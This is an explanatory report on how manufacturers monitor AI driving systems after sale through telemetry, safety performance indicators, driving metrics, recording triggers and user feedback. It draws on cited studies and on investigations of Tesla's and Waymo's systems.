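# Monitoring AI driving systems after sale with telemetry, metrics and user feedback

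## What a manufacturer monitors after a car is sold, and why

After selling a car with an AI driving system, the manufacturer monitors how the system behaves on public roads. The manufacturer uses telemetry (data that the car records and sends wirelessly), metrics that engineers compute from this data, and reports from drivers, passengers and bystanders. The aim is to detect when the system doesn't perform as claimed, and then to fix the fault.

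SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 despite its name, because Tesla requires drivers to pay attention and step in when needed (Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026). At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, and nobody needs to supervise it while it drives. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a backup driver at Level 3, and passengers or an empty car at Levels 4 and 5. This affects monitoring because the data show when a supervising driver brakes or grabs the wheel, a signal that an empty robotaxi can't provide.

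Engineers design both kinds of system for particular operating conditions, meaning certain roads, speeds, weather and traffic. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a review of how developers build and run automated driving software, describes these conditions as restrictions that keep a function safe given its limitations. Most such systems also change after sale through over-the-air updates, which are software changes the manufacturer sends to the cars wirelessly. An update can repair thousands of cars without a workshop visit, but it can also put a new fault into all of them within days. It also makes some of the evidence about the previous version out of date.

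### Why testing before sale leaves the question open

Engineers test a driving system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads before anyone buys it. But a learned system gets its behaviour from training examples, so nobody can list in advance the situations where it will fail. Track tests typically use standard dummies in place of pedestrians and cars. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to those dummies while it still fails on real pedestrians in different clothing.

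*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees knew several ways to add test scenarios but no established method for deciding when the scenarios covered enough. One described models that behave differently after engineers compress them to fit the computer in the car. Another, whose job is to build structured safety arguments, found "safe enough" hard to define. Nine people, seven of them recruited by convenience, cannot show how common any practice is, but they are the people who would use a method for deciding when to stop adding scenarios if the industry had one.

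Distance is the other difficulty, and some arithmetic helps. Take a hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars, each driving 20 km a day with the system on, so that together they cover 1 million km a day. In this hypothetical fleet the system brakes without need 2 times per 100,000 km, which comes to 20 times a day. After a faulty update it does so 3 times per 100,000 km, or 30 times a day. (The same hypothetical fleet supplies the worked numbers in later sections.)

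Suppose that the manufacturer drove 1 million km of road tests before sale, and that the system has another fault that occurs on average once every 10 million km. That fault had roughly a one in ten chance of occurring during the tests, but it would occur in the hypothetical fleet about every ten days.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system does what its manufacturer claims, including signalling its own limits. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a psychological state of the user from properties of the system such as competence and reliability. A person may trust a system more or less than it warrants. According to *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), too much trust leads people to misuse unreliable systems, and too little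 leads them to leave reliable ones unused.

| | The driver relies on the system | The driver does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **System sound** | The car keeps its lane on a clear motorway while the driver watches the road and lets it steer. | The driver switches off lane keeping that works well, and drifts out of the lane when tired. |
| **System faulty** | Low sun blinds the cameras, no warning comes, and the driver leaves the system on. | After several needless brakings the driver switches the system off and drives by hand. |

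The table doesn't show why the driver relies on the system. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) restates a stricter test from research on industrial automation, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A driver who relies on a sound system because of an advertisement is in the right cell by luck, and would rely on it just as readily after a bad update. The same car can also belong in both rows if its system is sound on a dry motorway but faulty in fog. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses "specificity" for how finely a person's trust follows the context, and "resolution" for how far trust moves when the system's capability changes.

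Customer satisfaction scores are too coarse to reveal a change in a rare fault. In the hypothetical fleet, a car driven 20 km a day brakes unnecessarily about once every 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. After the faulty update, the interval shrinks to about four and a half years, a change no driver could perceive. Over thirty days, the fleet would produce 600 unnecessary brakings before the update and 900 after it. Even if each happened to a different car, more than 98% of drivers would experience none in either month, so a satisfaction score would barely reflect the 50% increase.

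Customer feedback can also mislead because people may be pleased with a car for bad reasons. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that passengers can give favourable ratings while trying to get round a car's refusal to speed. It treats reported trust, intention to delegate, actual use and understanding of the system's limits as separate measures, so a high score on one is little evidence of a high score on the others. Customer surveys also miss pedestrians, whom a fault may endanger.

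### What counts as untrustworthy behaviour

Untrustworthy behaviour is a serious, repeated or systematic departure from what the manufacturer claims for the system, whether or not anyone noticed it. One harmless hesitation at a junction would hardly qualify, but it might if the system hesitated at every junction of that type.

Braking for nothing is the clearest example. The car slows hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind may have no time to react. This is hard for outsiders to confirm. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so the crashes do not prove that they braked unnecessarily.

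Passing a stopped school bus is easier to judge, because the law is clear and the bus often carries a camera. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 incidents of driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, illegally passing school buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Atlanta's schools recorded nine more.

A system may also fail by not warning the driver when it reaches a limit. No camera sees well into glare, but a car that warns its driver in time is still doing what its manufacturer claims. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation of FSD over concern that it did not give this warning. According to Malay Mail, the agency said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare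 and dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that may have had this cause, one of them fatal. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall.

### The monitoring loop

A manufacturer that wants to catch such behaviour has to work through a sequence of steps. Here they are for unneeded braking in the hypothetical fleet:

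1. The manufacturer states a claim, for example that the car does not brake hard on a motorway without cause.
2. Engineers turn the claim into a measure: unneeded brakings per 100,000 km. If they attach a threshold whose breach casts doubt on the claim, the measure becomes a safety performance indicator.
3. The car makes a recording of each hard braking and sends it to the manufacturer.
4. People report what they experienced, in a complaint, a voice note or a questionnaire about trust.
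5. Analysts combine the two, matching a driver's account with the recording from the same minute.
6. Someone has to detect a change, which means deciding whether 30 events a day in place of 20 reflects the update, the weather or chance.
7. Engineers correct the fault with a new update, or narrow the operating conditions until they have one. Reporting laws may oblige the manufacturer to tell a regulator.
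8. They check the correction by returning to the same measure on the repaired cars, to see whether the rate has come back down to 2 per 100,000 km.

Monitoring of this kind is popular, but evidence that it works is limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on machine learning systems of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine tested monitoring in live use. It also found that software does much of the observing and detecting, but that setting up the monitors, investigating and responding still take a lot of human work.

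The last step, checking whether a fix worked, is easy to neglect, and Waymo's incidents with school buses show why it matters. Waymo said that it had completed a software remedy in November 2025, and it announced a voluntary recall in December. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after it was completed. The inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but a citation requires somebody to see a violation and act on it, so citations can fall faster than violations.

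One of the later incidents, in which a person gave the car a wrong answer, also suggests how a software fix can fail to solve a problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator.

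### What telemetry, metrics and people's accounts each leave out

A log of that January encounter would contain a stop, a question, an answer and a departure. Software that sorted encounters by the agent's answer would file it under buses without active signals, and nothing would look wrong. Only video showed the extended arms. Telemetry is the best record of what the car sensed and did from one second to the next, including events that no occupant noticed, but errors in the sensors and labels carry over into it. If the software fails to detect glare, it will not log glare. Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

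Metrics can show changes that no single recording or driver could reveal, such as the rise from 20 to 30 unneeded brakings a day in the hypothetical fleet. They omit anything nobody chose to count, and an average can hold steady while the rate doubles at one bridge. Calculating a rate also requires two counts that cover the same cars over the same period. Waymo's safety chief said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, and Austin counted 23 violations, but these figures can't be combined into a rate because one is national and the other is local.

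Manufacturers use surveys and complaints to learn what no sensor records, such as whether drivers believe the system works in fog, why they took over, and why they stopped using it. People outside the car also report what its cameras or software got wrong. These reports give incomplete coverage of rare faults, since most people never encounter one and some who do fail to notice.

### What practitioners say they do

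Developers of AI systems in general already use both metrics and user feedback to find problems. In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked 34 practitioners how they discover untrustworthy behaviour in their systems, 23 through a questionnaire and 11 in interviews. The most used methods were metrics, learning from user feedback and examining a model's input features. Half of the 34 said they had not fixed a problem after finding it. Of the twelve who answered a question about the obstacles, seven said a fix would have taken too much time and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse.

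This is weak evidence about cars. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and then through those people's contacts. Participants had an average of two years of experience in AI, and more than half said that at most 30% of their projects reached live use. Trustworthiness in the study meant transparency, fairness, security and privacy, which leaves out most of what can go wrong when a self-driving car encounters a school bus.

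A newer and larger survey found less use of user feedback. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) questioned 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom monitored their live systems. Of all respondents, 47% relied on automated monitoring, 19% on manual monitoring and 9% on user feedback, while 2%, about two people, combined all three. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Baldassarre and colleagues asked about several strategies that a team might use together, while the 2025 figures put each respondent in one category. The newer sample is also skewed, since the researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel, most respondents came from Pakistan, Australia and the United States, and education was the most common field of work.

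## Turning claims about a driving system into measures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. Engineers build it as a tree in which a broad claim, such as that the car is safe enough for motorways, rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence from tests and analysis. Much of this evidence dates from before the sale, so engineers attach measures to the claims to check whether the claims still hold on the road.

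### From a claim to a number

Engineers can't count violations of the claim that "the car does not brake hard without cause" until they define "hard" and "cause". Those responsible for the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars might define hard braking as slowing at more than 4 m/s² (losing more than 4 metres per second of speed every second), and cause as something real in the car's path or about to enter it.

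The claim also depends on assumptions, which engineers need to write down because any of them can fail while the software stays the same. One assumption is that the cameras point in the direction the software is calibrated for, but a garage may shift them when it replaces the windscreen. Another is that the map has the right speed limits. If a car applies a 30 km/h limit on a motorway, it will brake hard for no reason.

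A car measures its own deceleration well, but its log isn't enough to establish whether hard braking had a cause. If the software detected an obstacle that did not exist, the log lists that obstacle. A human reviewer or separate software therefore has to check the video, and the measure becomes the number of hard brakings for which they find no cause.

A count also needs a unit of exposure. If owners drive half as much in January, the daily count will halve even though the system is no better. Dividing by the distance driven with the system on removes this effect. Distance is the wrong unit for some other claims. A car can cover 1,000 km of motorway without meeting a school bus, so illegal passes need to be measured per bus encountered.

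The threshold should be based on the harm the claim is meant to prevent, which for unneeded braking is mostly a rear-end collision. If the safety case for the hypothetical fleet allows one such collision per 200 million km, and engineers expect one in 5,000 unneeded brakings to cause one, the threshold is 5,000 unneeded brakings per 200 million km, or 2.5 per 100,000 km. The system met this threshold at its original rate of 2 but breaches it at 3, the rate after the faulty update. The one-in-5,000 estimate is the least certain number here. If the true figure is one in 2,500, the threshold should be 1.25, and the system was already above it before the update.

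Finally, the measure needs a named person who must act when the rate passes 2.5 and has the authority to, for example, withdraw the update. Otherwise several teams may watch the rate rise, each expecting another to act.

### Safety performance indicators

A measure built this way is a safety performance indicator, a term defined in the standard UL 4600. According to AutoVision News, Underwriters Laboratories Standards & Engagement introduced this safety standard for autonomous products in 2020 and updated it in 2022 and 2023. It applies to any system that lets a human driver look away from the road. It doesn't cover Level 2 systems, but their manufacturers can still use the same method.

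Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal for the ANSI/UL 4600 standard. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires an indicator to have a metric with measured values, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that becomes false when the metric crosses the threshold. The percentage of objects a camera fails to detect, such as 1%, is only a metric. To make it an indicator, engineers must work out what percentage would make the claim false, given how many of these failures the other sensors can make up for.

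They call any other figure a key performance indicator, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, which passengers care about but which might have little to do with crashes. A proposal for UN guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses the terms differently. It reserves safety performance indicators for the driving system and uses key performance indicators to evaluate the manufacturer's safety management, meaning the company's procedures for handling risk.

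A single event doesn't necessarily breach a threshold. AutoVision News gives the example of a car that rolls over its owner's foot when summoned from a parking space. Once in a billion summonses might be acceptable, but once in a hundred isn't, and the manufacturer has to set a limit between the two. Koopman and Kane point out that if the limit is one incident per 100 million km, engineers must search the whole fleet's history to tell whether an incident is the one the limit allows or part of a trend.

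Lagging measures count harm already done, such as crashes. Leading measures count events that help engineers predict harm, such as near misses and unneeded brakings. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging measures alone. The hypothetical fleet shows why. At one collision per 5,000 unneeded brakings, the original system, with 20 unneeded brakings a day, causes a collision about every 250 days, and the faulty update, with 30, causes one about every 167 days. Over three years, the update would cause six or seven collisions instead of four or five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engineers could detect the ten extra brakings a day far sooner.

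But a leading measure is useful only to the extent that it predicts harm. The standard highly recommends that developers compare predictions based on leading measures with later results from lagging ones, and recalibrate. A later section covers whether near misses predict crashes. Regulators are also moving toward monitoring and leading measures. New UN rules already require manufacturers to monitor automated driving continuously after deployment (UN News, 2026). On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding leading safety performance indicators to the next phase of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

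UL 4600 also requires developers to link each indicator's data to the version of the system that produced it. If only half of the hypothetical fleet had received the faulty update so far, the fleet would average 2.5 unneeded brakings per 100,000 km, exactly the permitted rate, even though the updated cars were at 3.

Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers at two Volkswagen companies, stress that a claim is false if its indicator breaches the threshold, but can also be false while the indicator stays within it. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for each to have an indicator.

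### Agreeing on what to measure

Probably no single person can fill in the whole chain from claim to owner. Safety engineers know which failures matter but may not know what the software can measure, and the people who built the camera software may have the opposite problem. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a procedure for bringing these experts together. They applied it to prototype Level 4 vehicles in autotech.agil, a German research project with around 40 partner institutions.

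Safety engineers begin with a scenario, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. The car might hit the pedestrian after failing to detect them, so the engineers want to know the probability of a missed detection. A car cannot measure this directly while driving, because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. Perception software specialists then propose proxies. They can run several versions of the perception model on the same scene and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They can also record the time of day, weather and speed, which all affect detection.

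The specialists separately work upwards from the ways their own component can fail. Direct sunlight can overexpose a camera, a plastic bag can cover part of the lens, and a part can overheat. From these failures they derive further measures, such as a temperature reading or a flag that marks the camera as impaired. Coordinators enter everything in a common log with a description, a unit, a range of possible values and an estimate of uncertainty, and merge the duplicates. System architects then check whether the system can send each value from the component that produces it to the one that uses it. If it can't, the team has to drop or replace the measure.

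The evidence for the procedure is its authors' experience, and they had no similar project without it for comparison. They found that clear roles and joint workshops helped, but that the specialists often saw the requests as an extra burden and the project did not achieve fully traceable documentation. They do not cover thresholds, and they leave monitoring of whole fleets to future work. The proxies also introduce new assumptions. For example, several versions of a model trained on the same images may agree with one another and all fail to detect the same pedestrian.

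### The main driving measures

Engineers can use published measures for some claims. SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines measures that evaluators can apply to single test scenarios or add up over a period of driving on public roads. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a set for driverless taxis and delivery vehicles (AVSC, 2021). The table gives common measures in simplified form.

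| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed |
| Required deceleration | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) |
| Post-encroachment time | moment the second road user reaches a spot − moment the first one left it |
| Hard-braking rate | hard brakings ÷ distance with the system on |
| Intervention rate | driver interventions ÷ distance with the system on |
| Rate of minimal risk manoeuvres | controlled stops and similar manoeuvres ÷ distance with the system on |
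| Traffic-rule violation rate | violations ÷ situations in which the rule applied |

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 40 m behind another travelling at 20 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 40 ÷ 10 = 4 s. To avoid a collision, the car behind must slow by 10 m/s before it closes the gap. Under constant braking, the square of the closing speed equals twice the deceleration times the distance, so the required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 40) = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking.

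Both results, 4 s and 1.25 m/s², hold only if the car in front keeps its speed. If it brakes at 6 m/s² at that moment, it stops after 33 m. The car behind, travelling at 30 m/s, then has 73 m to stop and must immediately brake at about 6.1 m/s², so both results greatly understate the danger.

Time to collision also doesn't measure how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash. A car 4 m behind another and closing at 1 m/s has the same 4 s, but needs to brake at only 0.125 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m apart, the rear car is tailgating badly but has no time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. Engineers detect such tailgating with time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's own speed, which here is a third of a second.

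Researchers recommend different time-to-collision thresholds for different surroundings, according to Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, who suggest 1.5 to 1.6 s for junctions and similar areas. They also report that Toyota's Woven Planet counted a close call in simulation when the car came within 25 cm of another road user, had a time to collision below 1.5 s or had a headway below 1 s.

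Post-encroachment time suits encounters where paths cross. If a pedestrian steps out of the car's path at 12.0 s on the recording and the car reaches that spot at 13.2 s, the value is 1.2 s. The measure doesn't show how the gap came about. A car that detects the pedestrian late and brakes hard to a stop may reach the spot five seconds after they have left it, so the encounter will look calm by this measure.

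The hard-braking rate also mixes good emergency stops with needless ones unless somebody reviews them, and it can fall because the system has begun to miss obstacles it should brake for. The intervention rate is hard to interpret because drivers take over for many reasons, including impatience. It can fall because the system has improved, or because drivers trust the system too much and no longer intervene when they should.

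The number of minimal risk manoeuvres, which are meant to stop the car safely when the automated system cannot continue, is just as ambiguous. A rise may mean that the system has more faults or that its software has become better at recognising its limits. The count also leaves out where the car stopped, which matters because stopping in a live traffic lane can be dangerous.

Traffic rules look easier, since most can be written as a measurement with a limit. Perren and colleagues examined 165 British road rules relevant to slow automated vehicles and judged that a metric and threshold could monitor 149 of them. They also point out that an automated vehicle should never knowingly break the law, so it cannot directly detect its own violations. This is somewhat too strong, because engineers can later run the recordings through better software. However, nothing would prompt the car to save a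 recording at the time of the violation.

### How much a set of measures can catch

TRL, a British transport research organisation, wrote that analysis as part of a monitoring framework for the UK Department for Transport. The framework covers driverless pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph, though TRL intended it to extend to other vehicles. A regulator sets a minimum list of measures, and each manufacturer adds others that test the arguments in its own safety case. Auditors check that the company can do this monitoring, both before approval and periodically afterwards. Once the vehicles are in service, data is saved and an investigation begins whenever an event crosses a threshold. The regulator receives reports of severe cases immediately and of the rest periodically.

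Perren and colleagues then tested whether the proposed measures could detect hazardous events. They listed the events by cause and by who was affected, and assessed which measures could plausibly detect each one. All 366 events involving harm, such as collisions and injuries to passengers, had at least one lagging measure that might detect them. Activation of occupant protection systems covered 81% of these events, while sensors for impacts with pedestrians and cyclists covered 9%.

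For leading measures, they used 330 events, mainly near collisions and harsh or evasive manoeuvres. Coming too close to another object and leaving the operating conditions each covered 67% of the events, and exceeding the speed limit covered 7%. The leading measures could not catch 19 of the events, all of them near collisions in which the vehicle's perception had failed. Measures of distance do not work when the software has not detected the other object.

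These percentages are best cases because Perren and colleagues counted an event as covered if one plausible version of it would activate the measure, regardless of how reliably events of that kind would do so. For example, a light knock may be too weak to activate the airbag system.

They suggest watching for symptoms of poor perception, such as objects that appear and disappear, rapid changes in how the software classifies an object, or predicted paths that are physically impossible. An object that the software never detects produces none of these symptoms, so they also suggest sources outside the driving system: daily inspections for unexplained damage, police reports, and a telephone line or website for the public. A vehicle might run over somebody's foot and have neither a sensor reading nor a dent afterward. They warn that a public line could also bring in many irrelevant reports, and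 they had no comparable scheme to help them judge how well it would work.

### Qualities other than avoiding collisions

A car that never hits anything can still confuse other drivers, make its passengers uncomfortable or detect some pedestrians later than others. Manufacturers also make claims about these problems, and engineers can define measures for those claims.

AVSC (2023) recommends measuring a car's predictability by comparing it with human drivers observed on the road. Engineers might record where people start braking before a certain junction, and count how often the car starts braking much earlier or later. Matching human drivers is a doubtful goal where most of them speed, so engineers also have to choose which drivers the car should imitate.

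Comfort depends partly on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Perren and colleagues report that Woven Planet flagged braking in simulation as uncomfortable when jerk fell below −5 m/s³. It also flagged a simulated car as passive when the car had fallen behind the original recorded drive and was more than 5 m/s slower. A measure of passiveness is needed because a car can improve most of its collision figures by driving very slowly.

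Checking a claim of equal performance requires a separate rate for each group of road users. For example, a system might have 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, 95,000 with people on foot and 5,000 with wheelchair users. It detects 95 of the first group too late (0.1%) and 50 of the second (1%), or 145 in total. Over the same number of encounters after an update, it detects 57 and 80 too late, or 137 in total. The overall rate has improved, but wheelchair users are 60% more likely than before to be detected too late. Reviewers must label the groups themselves, because software that detects wheelchair users poorly may also misclassify them.

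Engineers need two figures to measure how accurately a system signals its limits, the issue in the US investigation of Tesla's system in glare. The first is the share of situations beyond the system's abilities in which it warned the driver early enough to take over. A system could score 100% on this by warning constantly, so the second is the share of warnings that were unnecessary. Somebody has to identify the situations the system could not handle without relying on its own log, for example by checking the video for blinding sun.

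### One score for trustworthiness

With so many measures, managers may want a single number. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (2024), in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, describe how to produce one using methods for making decisions on several criteria. They arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree and give each a numerical evaluation. They acknowledge that combining these evaluations means combining "oranges and apples", so they first convert them to a common scale, then combine them according to the trade-offs that the people concerned are willing to make.

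That scale has to represent somebody's preferences. Two unnecessary brakings per 100,000 km might score 80 out of 100, but no measurement can determine whether three should score 70 or 40. A passenger, a regulator and the driver of the car behind would probably choose different scores.

Combining scores into one number is more harmful when the purpose is to detect faults, because gains on some measures can hide a loss on another. Suppose a system scores 90 for avoiding collisions, 70 for comfort, 80 for predictability and 80 for signalling its limits. The average is 80. An update raises comfort and predictability to 90 each, but the car now often fails to warn of glare, and its score for signalling falls to 50. The average is still 80. If signalling counted double, the average would drop from 80 to 74, so whether anyone notices the fault depends on weights chosen beforehand.

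Awadid and colleagues discuss more flexible ways of combining scores than a plain average. Taking the lowest of the four, for instance, would show a fall from 70 to 50. But the result would be the same if comfort had fallen to 50, so the engineers would still have to check the individual scores to learn what had happened. Combining scores makes more sense for choosing between designs, where a company has to trade comfort against other qualities. For monitoring, separate thresholds work better because a high comfort score can't offset a missing warning.

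### Deciding to sell before the numbers exist

A manufacturer can collect measures from the road only after it has put cars there. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe this as a circular dependency. Only large-scale driving can resolve the uncertainty about a system's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to begin driving at that scale.

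The usual criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that the car does less harm than a comparable human driver. Demonstrating this in advance would probably take billions of miles of road tests, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them for every update. Koopman and Wagner instead propose a positive trust balance. This would let a manufacturer deploy with a reasonable expectation of safety, but without high confidence in it, if the manufacturer has tested as far as practicable, has followed rigorous engineering practice, has a strong safety culture, and will use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty and correct faults.

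Under this approach, the case for selling the car depends partly on monitoring. A manufacturer that can't detect near misses in its fleet, or can't act on them quickly, could not justify deploying the system, even with excellent test results. Waiting for several fatal crashes before correcting the system would also violate the conditions.

Koopman and Wagner require the expected level of safety to be acceptable from the first day. A developer may not lower its initial standards and sell an unfinished car just because it expects updates to fix the bugs. In practice, however, the company that judges whether its own safety expectation is reasonable also earns money from an early launch. This is why Koopman and Wagner put so much weight on safety culture, which is probably the hardest of the four conditions for an outsider to verify. Pedestrians and other drivers also bear part of the uncertainty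 without having been asked.

The greater difficulty is that the feedback itself can miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner point out that a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving would still be missing a substantial fraction of the events that happen once in 100 million miles. Each such event has a 37% chance of being absent. If there were 50 kinds, for example, about 18 would be missing. Together, those 18 would occur about once every 5.4 million miles, so the hypothetical fleet would meet one of them roughly every nine days.

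A hazard that is missing from the data and that no analyst imagined probably has no indicator. Ratiu and colleagues list this problem among the challenges to their own argument. They say that in an open and changing world, perhaps no set of indicators can sufficiently detect when a safety case is no longer valid.

Broad measures help to some extent, because engineers can count an effect without having foreseen its cause. AutoVision News describes developers who assume that trees stand only beside roads. If a tree falls across the road and the car detects it late, engineers can still count the hard braking. If the software never detects the tree, the problem may first appear in the collision count.

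Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators for such cases. One would raise an alarm whenever a loss occurs without a breach of any indicator lower in the safety case, which would mean that the set of indicators has a gap. Engineers could then fill the gap, but only after the loss had occurred.

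## Recording data in the vehicle and sending it to the manufacturer

A driving system's cameras produce far more data than a car can practically send, so engineers decide in advance which moments the car will save. Video of other moments is usually gone within a minute.

### From the camera to the database

Suppose a car in the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 brakes hard on a motorway bridge with nothing in front of it. Its cameras continuously record to a rolling buffer, a block of memory where new video overwrites the oldest. In this fleet, the buffer holds the last 30 seconds. A trigger is a rule or model in the vehicle that determines when to save and send a recording. In this case, when the deceleration passes 4 m/s², a trigger saves the 10 seconds before that moment and the 5 seconds after it. Without the buffer, the clip would start after the braking began, and reviewers could not see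 what the software reacted to.

The car also has to compress the video, because eight cameras that each produce 30 high-definition images a second generate roughly 6 Gbit/s. Compression reduces this about 150-fold, to 40 Mbit/s, largely by storing only what changes from one image to the next. This removes some fine detail, which may include a faint reflection that the software mistook for an obstacle. The car therefore also saves the objects the software listed at the time, the path it planned and its braking command.

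The car immediately sends a notice of a few kilobytes over the mobile network, with the type of trigger, the time, the place, the speed and the software version. The 75 MB clip may wait until the car reaches its owner's home Wi-Fi. The manufacturer's server then stores the clip with the notice. It also needs to store the version of the trigger, because engineers can change triggers with an over-the-air update. If they lower the braking threshold from 4 to 3 m/s², the number of clips will jump even though the cars drive as before.

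### What starts a recording

The trigger on the bridge was a fixed braking threshold. Such a rule is simple and easy to explain, but this one misses needless braking at 3.5 m/s². It also misses cases where the car passes close to a pedestrian without braking. Engineers could lower the threshold to 2 m/s², but then the cars would save clips at many ordinary traffic lights.

Drivers can catch failures that no one set a threshold for. The car can save a clip whenever the driver steers against the system, switches it off, or presses the accelerator to override unnecessary braking. These triggers miss problems that the driver does not notice or wrongly trusts the system to handle. The clip rarely shows why the driver intervened, so some manufacturers ask the driver to record a voice note or choose a reason from a menu.

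Engineers can also use the software's own uncertainty to decide what to record. A perception model gives each object it detects a confidence score, and a trigger can save scenes where the score is low or changes quickly. But *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) points out that a model can be highly confident and wrong. The trigger misses these errors, which are more dangerous than those made with low confidence.

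In shadow mode, a person drives while the system computes what it would do, without controlling the car. The car saves a clip when the system's choice differs enough from the driver's. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to propose selecting data this way on mass-produced cars. Shadow mode is well suited to finding needless braking. If the system would have braked at 5 m/s² but the driver continued at 110 km/h without trouble, the braking would probably have been unnecessary.

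A car that saves data only when the driver and the system disagree will save nothing if both overlook a cyclist. Many disagreements are harmless, such as a different choice of lane, and sometimes the driver is wrong. Engineers also can't observe how the system's choice would have turned out. If a driver brakes for a queue of traffic one second before the system would have, engineers can't tell from the recording whether the system would have stopped in time. They can simulate the rest of the scene, but only by assuming how everybody else would have reacted.

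*An Overview* also describes "one-class" models, which engineers train only on normal driving to flag anything unusual in the system's perception, predictions or plans. These models need no list of possible faults, but they can miss a fault that was common in the training data, and they may flag something unusual but harmless, such as a carnival float. A different model on the manufacturer's servers can screen the recordings again after upload.

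Any trigger has to run on the car's computer alongside the driving software. For their master's thesis, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) interviewed ten specialists about monitors that run while a car is driving. The difficulties they list include meeting strict time limits, using little computing power, and finding conditions that software can check on the road. Another is that engineers may have no access to a model's internal states, which rules out any trigger that depends on them.

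### A perception monitor and its results

Salvi and colleagues avoid this last difficulty with a monitor that needs no access to the object detector's internals. It predicts from the weather, light and similar conditions whether the detector is likely to miss an object.

Researchers ran a publicly available detector, YOLOv5, on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and noted where it missed an object. The images came with labels for weather, road type and time of day, and the researchers added measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur. A learning algorithm sorted 6,127 images into ten groups. Each group has a typical example and a rule that predicts whether the detector is reliable in such conditions. An image's degree of membership in a group is 1 ÷ (1 + d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the typical example and σ measures the spread of the group. Membership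 is 1 at the typical example and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

Two groups of conditions predicted unreliable detection. A typical example of the first was a very dark city street on a clear night, and a typical example of the second was a city street under an overcast daytime sky. Engineers can read such rules and exclude these conditions or collect more clips from them.

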